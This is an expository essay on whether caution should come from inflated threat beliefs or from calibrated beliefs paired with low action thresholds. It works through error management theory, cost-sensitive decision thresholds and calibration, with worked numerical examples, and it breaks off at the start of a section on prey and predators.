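# Biased threat beliefs versus calibrated beliefs with asymmetric action thresholds

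## Two ways to make an agent cautious

When an animal, a person, a state or a computer program cannot tell whether another agent is hostile, caution makes sense, because trusting an enemy may be ruinous while guarding against a friend usually wastes only a little effort. One way to make an agent cautious is to bias its threat beliefs, so that it overestimates the chance that others are hostile. Alternatively, an agent with an asymmetric action threshold estimates that chance as accurately as its evidence allows and takes precautions even when the chance is low.

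Psychologists and biologists disagree about whether evolution produced biased threat beliefs or calibrated beliefs with asymmetric action thresholds. Most of the debate is about error management theory, the theory that evolution favours minds that make the less harmful error more often. Engineers face the same choice when they build a program that must catch rare and harmful events, such as fraud. Below, the *threat estimate* is the probability an agent assigns to another agent being hostile, and the *action threshold* is the estimate above which it protects itself. A *false alarm* is treating a peaceful agent as hostile, and a *miss* is treating a hostile agent as peaceful.

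The usual illustration is the household smoke detector. It goes off over burnt toast, and its makers accept this because a detector that ignored toast might also stay silent in a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the comparison to the body's defences, such as panic, cough and vomiting. In his example, an animal hears a noise that a lion may have made. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. When the chance is right at that threshold, 99 in 100 flights are false alarms, and the animal is still behaving as well as it can. A technician could make a smoke detector more sensitive by amplifying the sensor's reading or by lowering the level that sets off the siren, and the householder would not know which had been done.

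### The action threshold

The example used throughout is an agent that meets a stranger and must either protect itself or trust. A miss costs 9, a false alarm costs 1, and correct choices cost nothing. The *cost ratio*, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, is 9. The agent's threat estimate is p.

If the agent trusts, it loses 9 with probability p, so trusting costs 9p on average. If it protects itself, it loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so protection costs 1 − p on average. It should protect itself when trusting is the dearer choice:

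9p > 1 − p, so 10p > 1, so p > 0.1.

At an estimate of 0.2, trusting costs 1.8 on average and protection 0.8, so the agent does well to protect itself although four out of five such strangers are peaceful. At 0.05 the figures are 0.45 and 0.95, and it should trust. With any other pair of costs the same steps give

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)),

or, in terms of the cost ratio, p > 1 / (1 + cost ratio).

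In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives this threshold for programs that sort cases into two classes. He gives the example of a bank that acts against the more likely possibility by declining a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Nesse's threshold is equivalent, although he calculates it by dividing the calories used in responding by the calories lost in an unanswered attack. In his table, fleeing uses 100 calories even when the lion is real, so an animal that fails to flee a real lion loses only 9,900 more calories than if it had fled. With 100 and 9,900 as inputs, the formula above again gives 1%.

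The threshold falls quickly at first and then slowly as the cost ratio rises. A ratio of 1 gives 0.5, 3 gives 0.25, 9 gives 0.1 and 99 gives 0.01. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, emphasise that a modest inequality of costs changes behaviour a great deal, while an enormous one adds comparatively little. They also show that accurate beliefs can lead to behaviour that looks odd from outside. In their example, a man approaches any woman he thinks has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he correctly believes that 2% of women are interested, he approaches every woman he meets and 98% of them turn him down.

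All this assumes an agent that wants the lowest average loss. An agent that instead wants a result it can guarantee with, say, 95% probability needs a different rule. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, works through this case.

### Where the estimate comes from

Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in. It starts from the base rate, the share of hostile agents among those one meets. Suppose this is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The rule multiplies these odds by how many times more common the evidence is among hostile agents than among peaceful ones. If hostile agents conceal their identity four times as often, a concealed identity raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%, and the agent in the example should now protect itself. An agent that minimises average loss needs to keep only this updated probability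 from its observations, as Simeone proves.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above. The base rate of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, and the concealed identity adds 1.39, giving −1.56, which is again 17%. A given piece of evidence changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting estimate, provided the pieces of evidence are independent among hostile agents and among peaceful ones. The action threshold of 0.1 has log-odds of −2.20.

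Ignoring the base rate leads to serious errors. McKay and Efferson imagine an airport guard who looks for a trait that 99% of terrorists and 20% of other passengers have. A guard who considers only that ratio, about five to one, stops everyone with the trait. If the guard also assumes that one passenger in ten is a terrorist, which McKay and Efferson call a radical overestimate, the odds that a passenger with the trait is a terrorist are 0.55, a probability of 35%. A guard who stops only people who are more likely than not to be terrorists then stops nobody. This second rule makes fewer errors, but it is worthless because it never catches a terrorist.

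Lowering the action threshold fixes this without changing the guard's estimates. With the costs of the running example, the threshold is 10%. The guard stops passengers with the trait because their probability, 35%, is far above the threshold. Passengers without the trait have a probability of about 0.14%, so the guard lets them through.

### The rival design

The other design leaves the cut-off at 0.5, where an agent simply acts on whichever possibility it thinks likelier, and puts the caution into the estimate. It multiplies the odds of hostility by the cost ratio before deciding. With a ratio of 9, an accurate estimate p becomes

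p′ = 9p / (9p + 1 − p).

| Accurate estimate p | Protect if p > 0.1 | Inflated estimate p′ | Protect if p′ > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | no | 0.16 | no |
| 0.05 | no | 0.32 | no |
| 0.10 | either | 0.50 | either |
| 0.20 | yes | 0.69 | yes |
| 0.50 | yes | 0.90 | yes |

The two designs lead to the same decision at every value of p, not only at the five in the table. The inflated estimate exceeds 0.5 exactly when 9p exceeds 1 − p, which is the inequality that produced the threshold of 0.1. In log-odds, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 moves it down by 2.20, the logarithm of 9, and inflating the estimate moves the estimate up by the same amount. The gap between estimate and threshold is therefore the same in both designs, and the agent's decision depends only on that gap.

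The two methods can also be combined. An agent that triples the odds of hostility and acts when the resulting probability is above 0.25 makes the same choices. So does an agent that updates correctly but starts out believing that 32% of strangers are hostile, when the true figure is 5%.

Observing these agents can therefore establish a *behavioural bias*, a tendency to make one kind of error more often than the other, but not a *cognitive bias*, a systematic departure of beliefs from those of a Bayesian with the same evidence. McKay and Efferson, who insist on this distinction, add that an agent may also be unsure whether the costs are unequal, and by how much. The agent will become more cautious if it raises its belief that they are unequal, its estimate of the ratio, or its estimate of the threat, and countless combinations of the three will have the same effect. McKay and Efferson call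 inferences from behaviour to belief "radically underdetermined".

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues are more sympathetic to the idea that evolution distorted beliefs, but in *The evolution of error* (2013) they accept the point for their own example of a pedestrian who always acts as if a car were coming. This useful habit could come from overestimating how often cars come, or from what they call a "cautious-action policy", in which the pedestrian estimates the risk accurately but follows a careful rule.

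### Calibration

Estimates are *calibrated* when they match frequencies. If a calibrated agent gives each stranger in a group a 10% chance of being hostile, about 10% of them are hostile. If the agent then inflates those estimates to 50%, still only about 10% of the strangers are hostile. The inflated estimates are *distorted estimates*, meaning that they depart systematically from what the evidence supports.

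Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. If 5% of strangers are enemies, an agent that ignores all evidence and gives every stranger a 5% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated. If it takes precautions only when its estimate exceeds 10%, it will also trust every enemy it meets. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) makes this point about forecasters in general and describes two further limits. Two calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities for the same day, because each probability is an average over a different set of days. A forecaster can also be calibrated over a whole population but badly wrong about a small group within it. A threat estimate could therefore pass a general check and still be far too high for newcomers, for example. An honest estimate has to be informative as well as calibrated, and the choice between the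 two designs affects only calibration.

### When the estimate has a second use

An agent loses nothing by inflating its threat estimate if it makes only one kind of decision, the stakes stay fixed, and it never passes the estimate to anyone. The two designs produce different results when the estimate has another use.

Suppose the agent must also decide whether to have the stranger expelled, and that expelling a peaceful agent is exactly as bad as keeping a hostile one. The right threshold for expulsion is then a 0.5 probability of hostility. If a stranger has a 0.2 probability of being hostile, the calibrated agent takes precautions but does not call for expulsion. The biased agent inflates that probability to 0.69 and calls for expulsion, although four out of five such strangers are peaceful. Inflated estimates also cause errors when the stakes of the original decision change. The calibrated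 agent only has to recalculate its threshold, while the biased agent has to rebuild its estimates or carry on with a level of caution that no longer fits.

Gopalan and Hu show that an agent with only calibrated predictions to go on can treat them as the true probabilities, whatever the payoffs. No other way of acting on those predictions will do better on average. Conversely, if predictions can safely be used this way for every decision, they are calibrated. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) splits the benefit into "no regrets", the guarantee just described, and "no surprises", which means that the agent's expected loss matches its actual loss on average. Inflating threat probabilities removes both benefits. An agent that puts the probability of betrayal at 0.32 when it is 0.05 will set aside reserves for more than six times as many betrayals as it will face.

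Sharing an inflated estimate makes matters worse, because the recipient may also be cautious. Suppose the agent sends its estimate to an ally who faces the same costs and therefore acts above 0.1. The cost ratio is then counted twice, once in the estimate and once in the threshold, so the ally takes precautions whenever the accurate estimate is above 1.2%. If the ally inflates the figure again before passing it on, an accurate 5% reaches the third party as 81%. Inflation need not destroy information, since a recipient who knows that the sender multiplied the odds by nine can divide by nine to recover the original. But this requires someone to record the factor and everyone to use the same one.

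An auditor faces a similar difficulty. The auditor can take the strangers the agent rated about 50% likely to be hostile and count how many were. If only one in ten was hostile, the estimates are wrong, but the auditor cannot tell from the count whether the agent misreads its evidence or its designers built in a margin on purpose. The auditor also cannot check whether nine was a sensible ratio, because no part of the system states it.

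*The Perils of Prudence* (1986) describes health regulators who work this way, dealing with uncertainty by choosing assumptions that yield high estimates of risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser write that if one set of assumptions implied one cancer case per 100,000 people and another implied one per 10,000, most agencies would use the higher figure "even if it were much less likely to be accurate". Anyone who then uses the published number, perhaps to compare one hazard with another, cannot tell how much caution has raised it above what the evidence supports.

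## The dispute in error management theory

An engineer can check whether a program inflates its threat estimates by reading the code, but psychologists studying an evolved mind have to argue from behaviour and from what natural selection would favour. Martie Haselton and David Buss began the argument in 2000 with error management theory, which they introduced to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. They reasoned that a man who courts an uninterested woman wastes some effort, while a man who overlooks an interested one loses a chance to have children. Selection should therefore favour men who err towards seeing interest. Haselton and Buss expected women to underestimate men's willingness to stay and help raise a child, because a woman who wrongly trusts a man may have to raise the child alone.

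*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) extended the theory to many other judgements, including the detection of snakes and other dangers. It also gave the definition of belief that its critics found most troublesome.

### What "adopting a belief" means

Haselton and Nettle take their mathematics from signal detection theory. In their snake example, an animal sees something that may be a snake or a stick, and must decide how much evidence to require before believing it is a snake. They measure the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a snake is to look like this than a stick is. They call a rule unbiased if the animal believes it is a snake whenever the ratio is above 1. Any lower cut-off is a bias towards believing there is a snake, and any higher one is a bias against it.

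The cut-off that serves the animal best depends on how common snakes are and on what each error costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is

(number of sticks per snake) × C(false alarm) / C(miss).

In the example there are nine sticks for every snake. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18. The animal should then believe there is a snake even when what it sees is up to about 5.5 times as typical of a stick as of a snake.

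An animal with accurate beliefs would do the same. Multiplying the odds of a snake, 1 to 9, by 0.18 gives odds of 1 to 50, a threat estimate of about 2%. A cost ratio of 50 puts the action threshold at 1/51, also about 2%. The formula is therefore the action threshold written in terms of evidence instead of probability.

Error management theory makes a claim about belief only because Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, an animal that puts the chance of a snake at 2% and jumps aside believes that there is a snake. In the ordinary sense, it believes that the object is almost certainly a stick and jumps as a precaution.

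Oddly, their definition of bias also counts an animal as biased when it only allows for the base rate. If the two errors are equally harmful, the best cut-off rises to 9 because most such things are sticks, and the definition treats this as a bias against seeing snakes. McKay and Efferson criticise the idea that a cut-off of 1 is unbiased, using the example of an airport guard who ignores the base rate.

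### Four meanings of "bias"

McKay and Efferson distinguish four kinds of bias, two in behaviour and two in belief, and call one of each pair trivial and the other interesting. The interesting kinds are the familiar ones, which are uneven errors in behaviour and un-Bayesian beliefs. The terms "behavioural bias" and "cognitive bias" still refer to these kinds when neither "trivial" nor "interesting" is added.

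An agent has a trivial behavioural bias if it chooses one option more often than the other, and an interesting bias if it makes one kind of error more often than the other. It can have an interesting bias without a trivial one. Suppose a guard tosses a coin to decide whether to search each of 1,000 visitors, 50 of whom are hostile. The guard searches about half of them, so there is no trivial bias, but he makes about 475 needless searches and misses about 25 enemies. The two biases can also run in opposite directions. McKay and Efferson imagine George Clooney approaching most of the women he meets but still missing opportunities more often than he is slapped, because so many of the women he passes over would have welcomed him.

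A trivial cognitive bias is the belief that one possibility is more likely than another. A guard who thinks that 95% of visitors are peaceful has one. Such a belief may be accurate, so only an interesting cognitive bias is a distorted threat estimate.

McKay and Efferson argue that much of the evidence error management theorists offer shows only a behavioural bias. One of their examples is coughing. People often cough when nothing harmful is in their airways, because a needless cough does much less harm than a disease. We can explain this without supposing that the body overestimates how many germs are present.

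### How little belief caution needs

The action threshold, which is 1/(1 + z) if z stands for the cost ratio, assumes an agent that always takes the cheaper option. Real agents waver, so McKay and Efferson let the probability of taking precautions rise smoothly with their expected advantage. For the agent to take precautions with a probability greater than some level T, its estimate must satisfy

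p > [1 / (1 + z)] × [1 + ln(T / (1 − T)) / k],

where k measures how strongly the agent's choices respond to differences in cost. As k grows, the agent wavers less and the second bracket shrinks towards 1, which leaves 1/(1 + z). For their graph they set T at 0.9 and k at 3, which makes the bracket about 1.73.

| Cost ratio z | Minimum estimate, almost no wavering | Minimum estimate for 90% reliability, k = 3 |
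|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.017 |

The threshold falls fastest when the asymmetry is small, because its slope is −1/(1 + z)², which quickly approaches zero as z grows. In the middle column, doubling the cost ratio from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold by 17 percentage points, while multiplying it elevenfold from 9 to 99 lowers it by only 9. A modest difference in costs can therefore produce strong caution, so strong caution is weak evidence of distorted belief.

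But this depends on how the agent's estimates are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, most of the change in behaviour does come from the first small asymmetries. If enemies are rare and hard to recognise, nearly all the estimates are tiny and a small asymmetry changes almost nothing. The man in McKay and Efferson's example, who correctly puts his chances at 2%, approaches nobody at a cost ratio of 9 and everybody at 99. Raising the ratio from 1 to 9 lowers the threshold by 2.20 in log-odds, and raising it from 9 to 99 lowers it by a further 2.40. So an agent that guards against a very rare danger has either a very large cost ratio or an inflated estimate. An observer who could rule out the large ratio would have some evidence of inflation.

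### Three beliefs behind one action

Ruling it out is difficult, because the observer does not know what the agent believes about the costs. McKay and Efferson model an agent that is unsure whether the costs are unequal at all. Let q be its belief that they are, and z the ratio it expects if they are. For an agent that does not waver, their model simplifies to

p > 1 / (2 + q(z − 1)).

If the agent is certain that the costs are unequal, q is 1 and the threshold is 1/(1 + z) again. If it is certain that they are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

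An agent might think that a stranger has a 12% chance of being hostile. It also thinks there is a 50% chance (q = 0.5) that the costs are unequal, and would put their ratio at 9 if they were. Its threshold for taking precautions is then 1/6, or about 17%, so it trusts the stranger. It would take precautions if it raised its threat estimate to 20%, that ratio to 14, or q to 0.8. It would also take precautions if it lowered its threat estimate to 10% but became certain that the costs were unequal and put the ratio at 10, so an agent can become more cautious while its threat estimate falls.

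The argument is sound, but it applies to observers who see only one kind of choice and cannot control the stakes. An experimenter who sets the same penalty for both errors learns more, because a participant who then bets on one possibility presumably thinks it at least 50% likely. McKay and Efferson accept this, provided that a wrong belief lowers the participant's earnings. If people guess the results of fair coin tosses, every pattern of guesses earns the same on average, so a habit of betting on streaks does not prove that they believe in streaks. They suggest instead telling participants that a shuffled sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. If the first two are hits, the chance of a third is 48/98, so betting on another hit lowers a participant's expected earnings.

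Even when people report their beliefs directly, two people who watch the same stranger and give different threat estimates are not necessarily biased. McKay and Efferson note that people with different past experience can justifiably start from different base rates, and may agree only after seeing a lot of the same evidence.

### Expected utility theory and the missing constraint

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent weights the value of each possible result of an action by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Such an agent will make the less harmful error more often, even when its beliefs are accurate. McKay and Efferson conclude that error management theorists are right if they claim only that evolved behaviour errs in the less harmful direction, but that this claim restates expected utility theory with reproductive success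 as the utility.

The theory makes a new claim if it holds that beliefs themselves are distorted, and that the distortion is adaptive because of the behaviour it produces. McKay and Efferson think this could be true, but they argue that it needs an extra assumption. Other things being equal, no beliefs serve an agent better than a Bayesian's, so something must have stopped evolution from producing Bayesian beliefs or made them require too many resources. For example, people tend to judge that the source of an approaching sound will arrive sooner than it does, which Haselton and Nettle explain by saying that it is better to be ready too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that an accurate estimate is better still, because the listener can use it and decide to get out of the way in good time. If some constraint makes accurate estimates impossible, however, erring early is safer than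 erring late. They mention the resources that neural circuitry requires as one possible constraint and leave others to investigate it.

Error management theory does not quite reduce to expected utility theory. A textbook utility maximiser weighs the consequences its errors would have now, while Haselton and Nettle propose that the consequences errors repeatedly had over evolutionary history set the bias, separately for each kind of problem. In a city without snakes, a utility maximiser who knows there are none would relax, but a person with an inherited bias might not. That bias could be a low threshold for action, however, so the difference does not support the claim that people overestimate the danger.

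Behaviour that breaks the rules of economics does not prove that beliefs are distorted. Johnson and colleagues point out that a starving animal may benefit from gambles that lower its average food intake, because selection acts on survival and reproduction, which do not rise in proportion to food. An animal could take such a gamble while knowing the odds perfectly.

### Cautious action policies

Ryan McKay had raised the same objection a year earlier with the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009), a search for false beliefs that evolution favoured for their own sake. They list several predictions from error management theory, including that people overestimate the aggression of others, particularly members of other ethnic groups. They answer that such people may hold no false belief and may instead be following "cautious action policies" of the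 form "when in doubt, do x".

To separate the two, they borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's version of the cautious pedestrian example. If people who look before crossing an apparently empty road had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, they would bet that the road was clear. A wrong guess either way would kill them, so the two errors are equally bad and their choice follows their belief.

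Dennett's earlier writing shows how easily a biased belief can be confused with a cautious threshold for action. In 1987 he suggested that an animal does well to believe it cannot beat some rivals that it could in fact beat, because the belief saves it the effort of making fine distinctions and protects it from losing on a bad day or to a lucky blow. An animal that declined to fight unless it was very likely to win would get much the same protection without the false belief.

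McKay and Dennett also argue that a mechanism can be useful even if the false beliefs it produces are not. Everyone would prefer a smoke detector that caught every fire and never gave a false alarm, because false alarms are of no use in themselves. The same may be true of false beliefs about danger. The only false beliefs they accept as adaptive in themselves are "positive illusions", such as a patient's unrealistic confidence of recovery. Some evidence suggests that this belief itself improves the patient's health.

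### Replies from error management theorists

In one of the replies printed in the same issue as the article, *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs*, Haselton and Buss (2009) fully accept that people could behave as if murderous intentions were more common than they are without believing it. But they argue that showing selection could have produced this arrangement does not show that it did, just as the fact that dogs cool themselves by panting does not show that humans have no sweat glands. They describe error management theory as neutral about where the bias occurs in the chain from perception through belief to action, and want researchers to settle the matter case by case.

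This reply exposes a gap in the argument about constraints. When an estimate has only one use, the two designs lead to the same decisions, so selection favors neither, and which one evolved could depend on which mutation came first. An evolutionary account needs a constraint, or some added benefit, only if it claims that distorted beliefs do better than accurate ones.

The comparison with sweat glands is limited because anatomists can see sweat glands, whereas biased beliefs and calibrated beliefs with asymmetric action thresholds both produce cautious behaviour. Observing that behaviour therefore does not show which design humans have. Haselton and Buss also go beyond neutrality when they say that many error management biases are "likely to entail misbeliefs". A theory that is neutral about where the bias is located cannot support that claim, so the claim needs support from outside the theory.

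They look for it in courtship. A man who falsely believes that a woman is interested may be more motivated to approach her and less afraid of rejection, and his confidence may make her interested. McKay and Dennett reply that a suitable policy would motivate him just as well, and they ask why selection would give men a fear of rejection and then false beliefs to calm it. They find the idea that confidence is attractive more promising, since the belief then changes the facts. This idea does not carry over well to threats, because treating a peaceful stranger as an enemy is more likely to make the stranger hostile than friendly.

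### Does overestimating pay?

Dominic Johnson, later lead author on *The evolution of error*, defends distorted belief more directly. *God would be a costly accident* (Johnson 2009) discusses the hypothesis that belief in watchful gods evolved because it keeps people from breaking social rules and suffering for it. Johnson accepts that atheists could avoid trouble with a cautious policy, and suggests that fear of gods may have required fewer resources or been easier to evolve. But he thinks error management theory gives a stronger answer: "it pays to overestimate the probability of detection, not to get it right".

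In a version of the running example, being caught costs 9, and behaving well when nobody is watching costs 1, the gain forgone. If the true chance of being caught is 5%, breaking the rule costs 0.45 on average and behaving well costs 0.95. A person who weighs the costs correctly but believes the chance is 32% will behave well and lose an extra 0.5 on average each time. Overestimating helps only someone who would otherwise take the costs too lightly, for example by treating punishment as no worse than a missed gain. That person behaves well only if they believe the chance of being caught is above 50%, so inflated estimates lead them back to the right decisions.

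Johnson's claim may therefore be true of people who underweight punishment, but it does not follow from one error being more harmful than the other. He also cites findings that religious beliefs help groups survive better than similar secular beliefs do. These findings concern whether religion is useful, and would hold whether or not believers overestimated their chances of being caught.

McKay and Dennett raise a further difficulty for any mind that relies on misleading itself. People who put on inverting lenses are badly disabled at first, but within days they learn to interpret the new signals and act normally. The same could happen with inflated threat estimates. If the part of the mind that makes decisions learns that strangers rated 50% likely to be hostile are hostile one time in ten, it will start to treat 50% as 10%, and if its threshold for caution stays at 50%, the caution will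 disappear. A distortion can last only if the receiver of the signal cannot correct for it, or if correcting for it takes too many resources. Some sensory systems seem to work without this correction. Inflated threat estimates may also be harder to correct for than lenses, because an agent that avoids everyone it suspects gets little experience to learn from.

Suppose a signal in an animal's brain sets off flight whenever the chance of attack is above 10%. One biologist might call it an exaggerated message that an attack is probable, and another an accurate message that an attack is possible, combined with a low threshold for fleeing. McKay and Dennett hold that a signal's meaning depends on how it connects with the rest of the mind and with the world, whatever label an observer gives it. If they are right, and the signal does nothing except set off flight, there may be no fact about which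 biologist is correct. If the animal also uses the signal for something else, the question has an answer.

### Biased beliefs and biased outcomes

In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) add a distinction between cognitive biases and outcome biases. They hold that cognitive biases can be optimal but outcome biases are suboptimal. An outcome bias differs from McKay and Efferson's behavioural bias. For example, an agent that raises nine false alarms for every miss has a behavioural bias, but its behaviour may be optimal if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

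Applied to the running example with a cost ratio of 9, the distinction sorts agents as follows.

| Agent | Cognitive bias | Takes precautions when the accurate estimate is above | Outcome bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate, threshold 0.1 | no | 0.10 | no |
| Inflated estimate, threshold 0.5 | yes | 0.10 | no |
| Inflated estimate, threshold 0.1 | yes | 0.012 | yes, too cautious |
| Accurate estimate, threshold 0.5 | no | 0.50 | yes, too trusting |

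The agent with an inflated estimate and a threshold of 0.5 shows how a cognitive bias can be optimal, because the inflated estimate compensates for a threshold that does not reflect the unequal harm of the two errors. The agent in the bottom row has an accurate estimate but still does badly. Selection acts on behavior, so it would remove the two agents with outcome biases but could leave the other two.

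Marshall and colleagues are dissatisfied with recent evolutionary explanations of biases such as overconfidence, which focus on the benefits of overestimating one's chances in a conflict or deceiving oneself to deceive others. They suggest that theorists may have to study the mechanisms that determine behaviour and how the limits of those mechanisms evolved. McKay and Dennett reach a similar position in their response to the commentaries. They write that it will remain an open question whether it is more efficient for a mind to misinform itself or to keep accurate information and adjust its policies, until someone evaluates how efficient known mechanisms are.

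### What the parties agree on

Everyone in the dispute accepts that when one error is more harmful than the other, behaviour should shift towards the less harmful one. Haselton and Buss, McKay and Dennett, and McKay and Efferson also agree that selection could have produced this behaviour with or without false beliefs, and that only evidence about particular judgements can show which it did. Johnson moved closer to this view in 2013, when he and his co-authors accepted that a cautious habit could come from a careful rule and an accurate estimate.

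Without that evidence, McKay and Efferson would assume by default that beliefs are accurate, because that is simpler, although they think some existing studies do point to real distortion. Haselton and Buss disagree and see no compelling reason to discount false beliefs. For threat estimates, the case for assuming accuracy is fairly strong, because people use their opinion of a stranger for many things besides deciding whether to be careful.

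## When a distorted estimate helps and what it costs

McKay and Efferson accept that distorted beliefs could be useful to an animal that cannot form accurate ones, but they leave others to work out what would prevent accurate beliefs. Johnson and colleagues suggest six constraints. An animal may lack the information or the brainpower to weigh its errors properly. A distorted belief may also use fewer resources than a cautious rule, work faster or evolve more easily. Finally, it may have evolved early and been hard to replace since.

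A constraint favours distorted beliefs only if it makes a low action threshold harder to build or run than an inflated threat estimate. Making exact calculation difficult is not enough, because an animal that can inherit a fixed inflation of its threat estimates can just as well inherit a fixed low threshold.

### Six constraints

Animals cannot keep accurate statistics on how often each kind of error happens or how much harm it does, and they may not notice their errors. An animal that walks past a predator too well fed to attack never finds out that it was in danger. This is a good reason for a fixed degree of caution to be inherited rather than worked out by each animal. But a biased belief ("multiply the odds by nine") and a low action threshold ("act at 10%") can each be inherited as a single setting, and an animal can follow either without knowing how harmful each error is.

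The argument from processing power has the same weakness. Johnson and colleagues say that weighing several variables at once is demanding and causes its own mistakes, so selection may have favoured biases that avoid the calculation. But an animal with calibrated beliefs and a fixed action threshold of 10% also avoids that calculation.

Efficiency and speed could favour either biased beliefs or lower action thresholds, depending on how the brain is wired. An animal that gathers evidence of a threat until the signal reaches a threshold will flee sooner if its brain either amplifies the signal or lowers the threshold. Johnson and colleagues list efficiency and speed as possible constraints but give no measurements of energy or time.

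Evolvability is more promising, because selection has to modify existing mechanisms. An old escape reflex might have a fixed threshold and respond to heat and pain as well as to strangers. Changing the threshold would disrupt all these responses, while amplifying only the signal for strangers would not. However, one threat signal could instead feed several reflexes, only one of which needs to be more sensitive. Amplifying that signal would then disrupt the other reflexes.

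The sixth constraint, the adaptive landscape, is that selection cannot move a population through a worse arrangement to a better one. Suppose some animals multiply the odds that a stranger is hostile by nine and guard against the stranger when the resulting probability is above 0.5. If they use their estimates for anything else, they would be better off with accurate estimates and a threshold of 0.1. A mutation that halves the inflation makes them trust strangers with a 10% to 18% chance of being hostile. A mutation that halves the odds at which they act makes them guard against strangers with a 5% to 10% chance. Either mutation alone makes their decisions about strangers worse, and only the two together leave those decisions unchanged.

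This trap depends on large mutations. A tiny reduction in the inflation changes the animal's behaviour only towards strangers very close to the threshold, where trust and protection are almost equally good choices. That change does little harm, and the slightly more accurate estimate may help elsewhere, so selection could remove the distortion in small steps. The argument applies equally to a population that started with accurate estimates and a low threshold, so it may explain why a population keeps a design, but not why that design would be inflated estimates.

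### Overconfidence under a fixed rule

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, which *Nature* published in 2011, describe a model in which false beliefs do beat accurate ones. Two agents want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that agent gets it for nothing. If both claim it, they fight, each pays c, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each agent knows its own strength but misjudges its rival's by an amount ε, too high half the time and too low the other half. An agent may also add a fixed amount k to its view of its own strength, which makes it overconfident if k is positive and underconfident if k is negative. It claims the resource whenever

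own strength + k > rival's apparent strength.

The agents claim the resource when they think they would win a fight and otherwise leave it alone. Neither r nor c appears in this rule, so the agents do not weigh costs. Costs and benefits affect only how well each agent reproduces, and selection can respond to them only by changing k.

For an agent that sees itself accurately, this is often a poor rule, because an agent can get the resource without being the stronger if its rival stays out. Suppose the rival looks exactly as strong as the agent, claims half the time and wins half the fights. An agent that claims gets the resource unopposed half the time and wins it in a fight a quarter of the time, and it pays for a fight half the time. Claiming is worth

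0.75r − 0.5c,

which is positive whenever r is more than two-thirds of c. Above that ratio, it even pays to challenge rivals who look slightly stronger. An agent that follows Johnson and Fowler's rule will do so only if it overrates itself.

The estimate of two-thirds is rough, because a rival who claims is more likely than not to be the stronger. But it is close to the result of Johnson and Fowler's simulations, in which misjudgements followed a normal distribution. When r/c was above about 0.7, the only stable population of identical agents was overconfident, and below that it was underconfident. Accurate agents were stable only exactly at the turning point. The turning point fell to 0.45 when a fight reduced the winner's payoff by only a fifth of c, because the stronger agent then lost little by fighting.

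With misjudgements of fixed size ε, the results are less tidy but Johnson and Fowler can derive them exactly. Overconfidence with k = ε is the only stable outcome when r/c is above 3/2. The newcomer that sets this limit is an underconfident agent with k = −ε. Let F be the probability that an agent is stronger than its rival by less than 2ε. Compared with the newcomer, an overconfident agent gets the resource more often by F/2 and has to fight more often by 3F/4. It does better if

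r × F/2 > c × 3F/4, so r/c > 3/2.

Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident agents is stable, and so is a population of accurate agents if ε is small enough. Below 1/3, a population of underconfident agents is stable, and so is a mixture of accurate and very underconfident agents when uncertainty is moderate.

The rule itself shows what the overconfidence does. Moving k to the other side gives

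own strength − rival's apparent strength > −k.

An agent that judges its own strength correctly and claims against any rival who seems stronger by less than k would make the same claims as an agent that overestimates its own strength by k. The model contains no such accurate agent. Every agent in it that judges its own strength correctly backs down from any rival who seems even slightly stronger, and loses to overconfident agents because of that cut-off. The model therefore shows that a distorted estimate can compensate for a fixed cut-off, but not that the distortion beats a better cut-off.

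Johnson and Fowler point out that their agents behave as if they had calculated the expected result of a risky choice and required a certain premium for taking it. They regard overconfidence as a short cut to the same behaviour, and Johnson and colleagues add that it needs much less information. But it needs less because the agent inherits a suitable k instead of calculating it from r, c and ε. An agent that inherited the same number as a cut-off would need just as little information.

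*Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* reports a simulation that raises the same issue for beliefs about the value of food. Selection favoured animals that overestimated this value, either always or when they were hungry. The researchers do not dispute that this may be only because overestimating made the animals fight for food more often. If so, distorting any other belief that affects the decision to fight could have had the same effect, and the simulation does little to explain why this particular belief should be false.

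Only relative strength matters in Johnson and Fowler's model, so an agent that overrates itself behaves like one that underrates its opponent. Selection favours underestimating the danger when the prize is valuable enough, and overestimating it only when the losses from fighting are large compared with the prize, so the result doesn't support suspicion in general. Greater uncertainty about the opponent makes the bias larger in both cases. Johnson and Fowler warn that a bias that evolved under one ratio of gains to losses can do harm when the ratio changes, as it may have done for war.

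### Should prey overestimate predators?

Biologists argued in the 1990s about whether an animal should overestimate the danger from predators. Bouskila and Blumstein started the debate in 1992 by claiming that it usually should. Johnson and colleagues, who include Blumstein, cite the claim as an example of error management.

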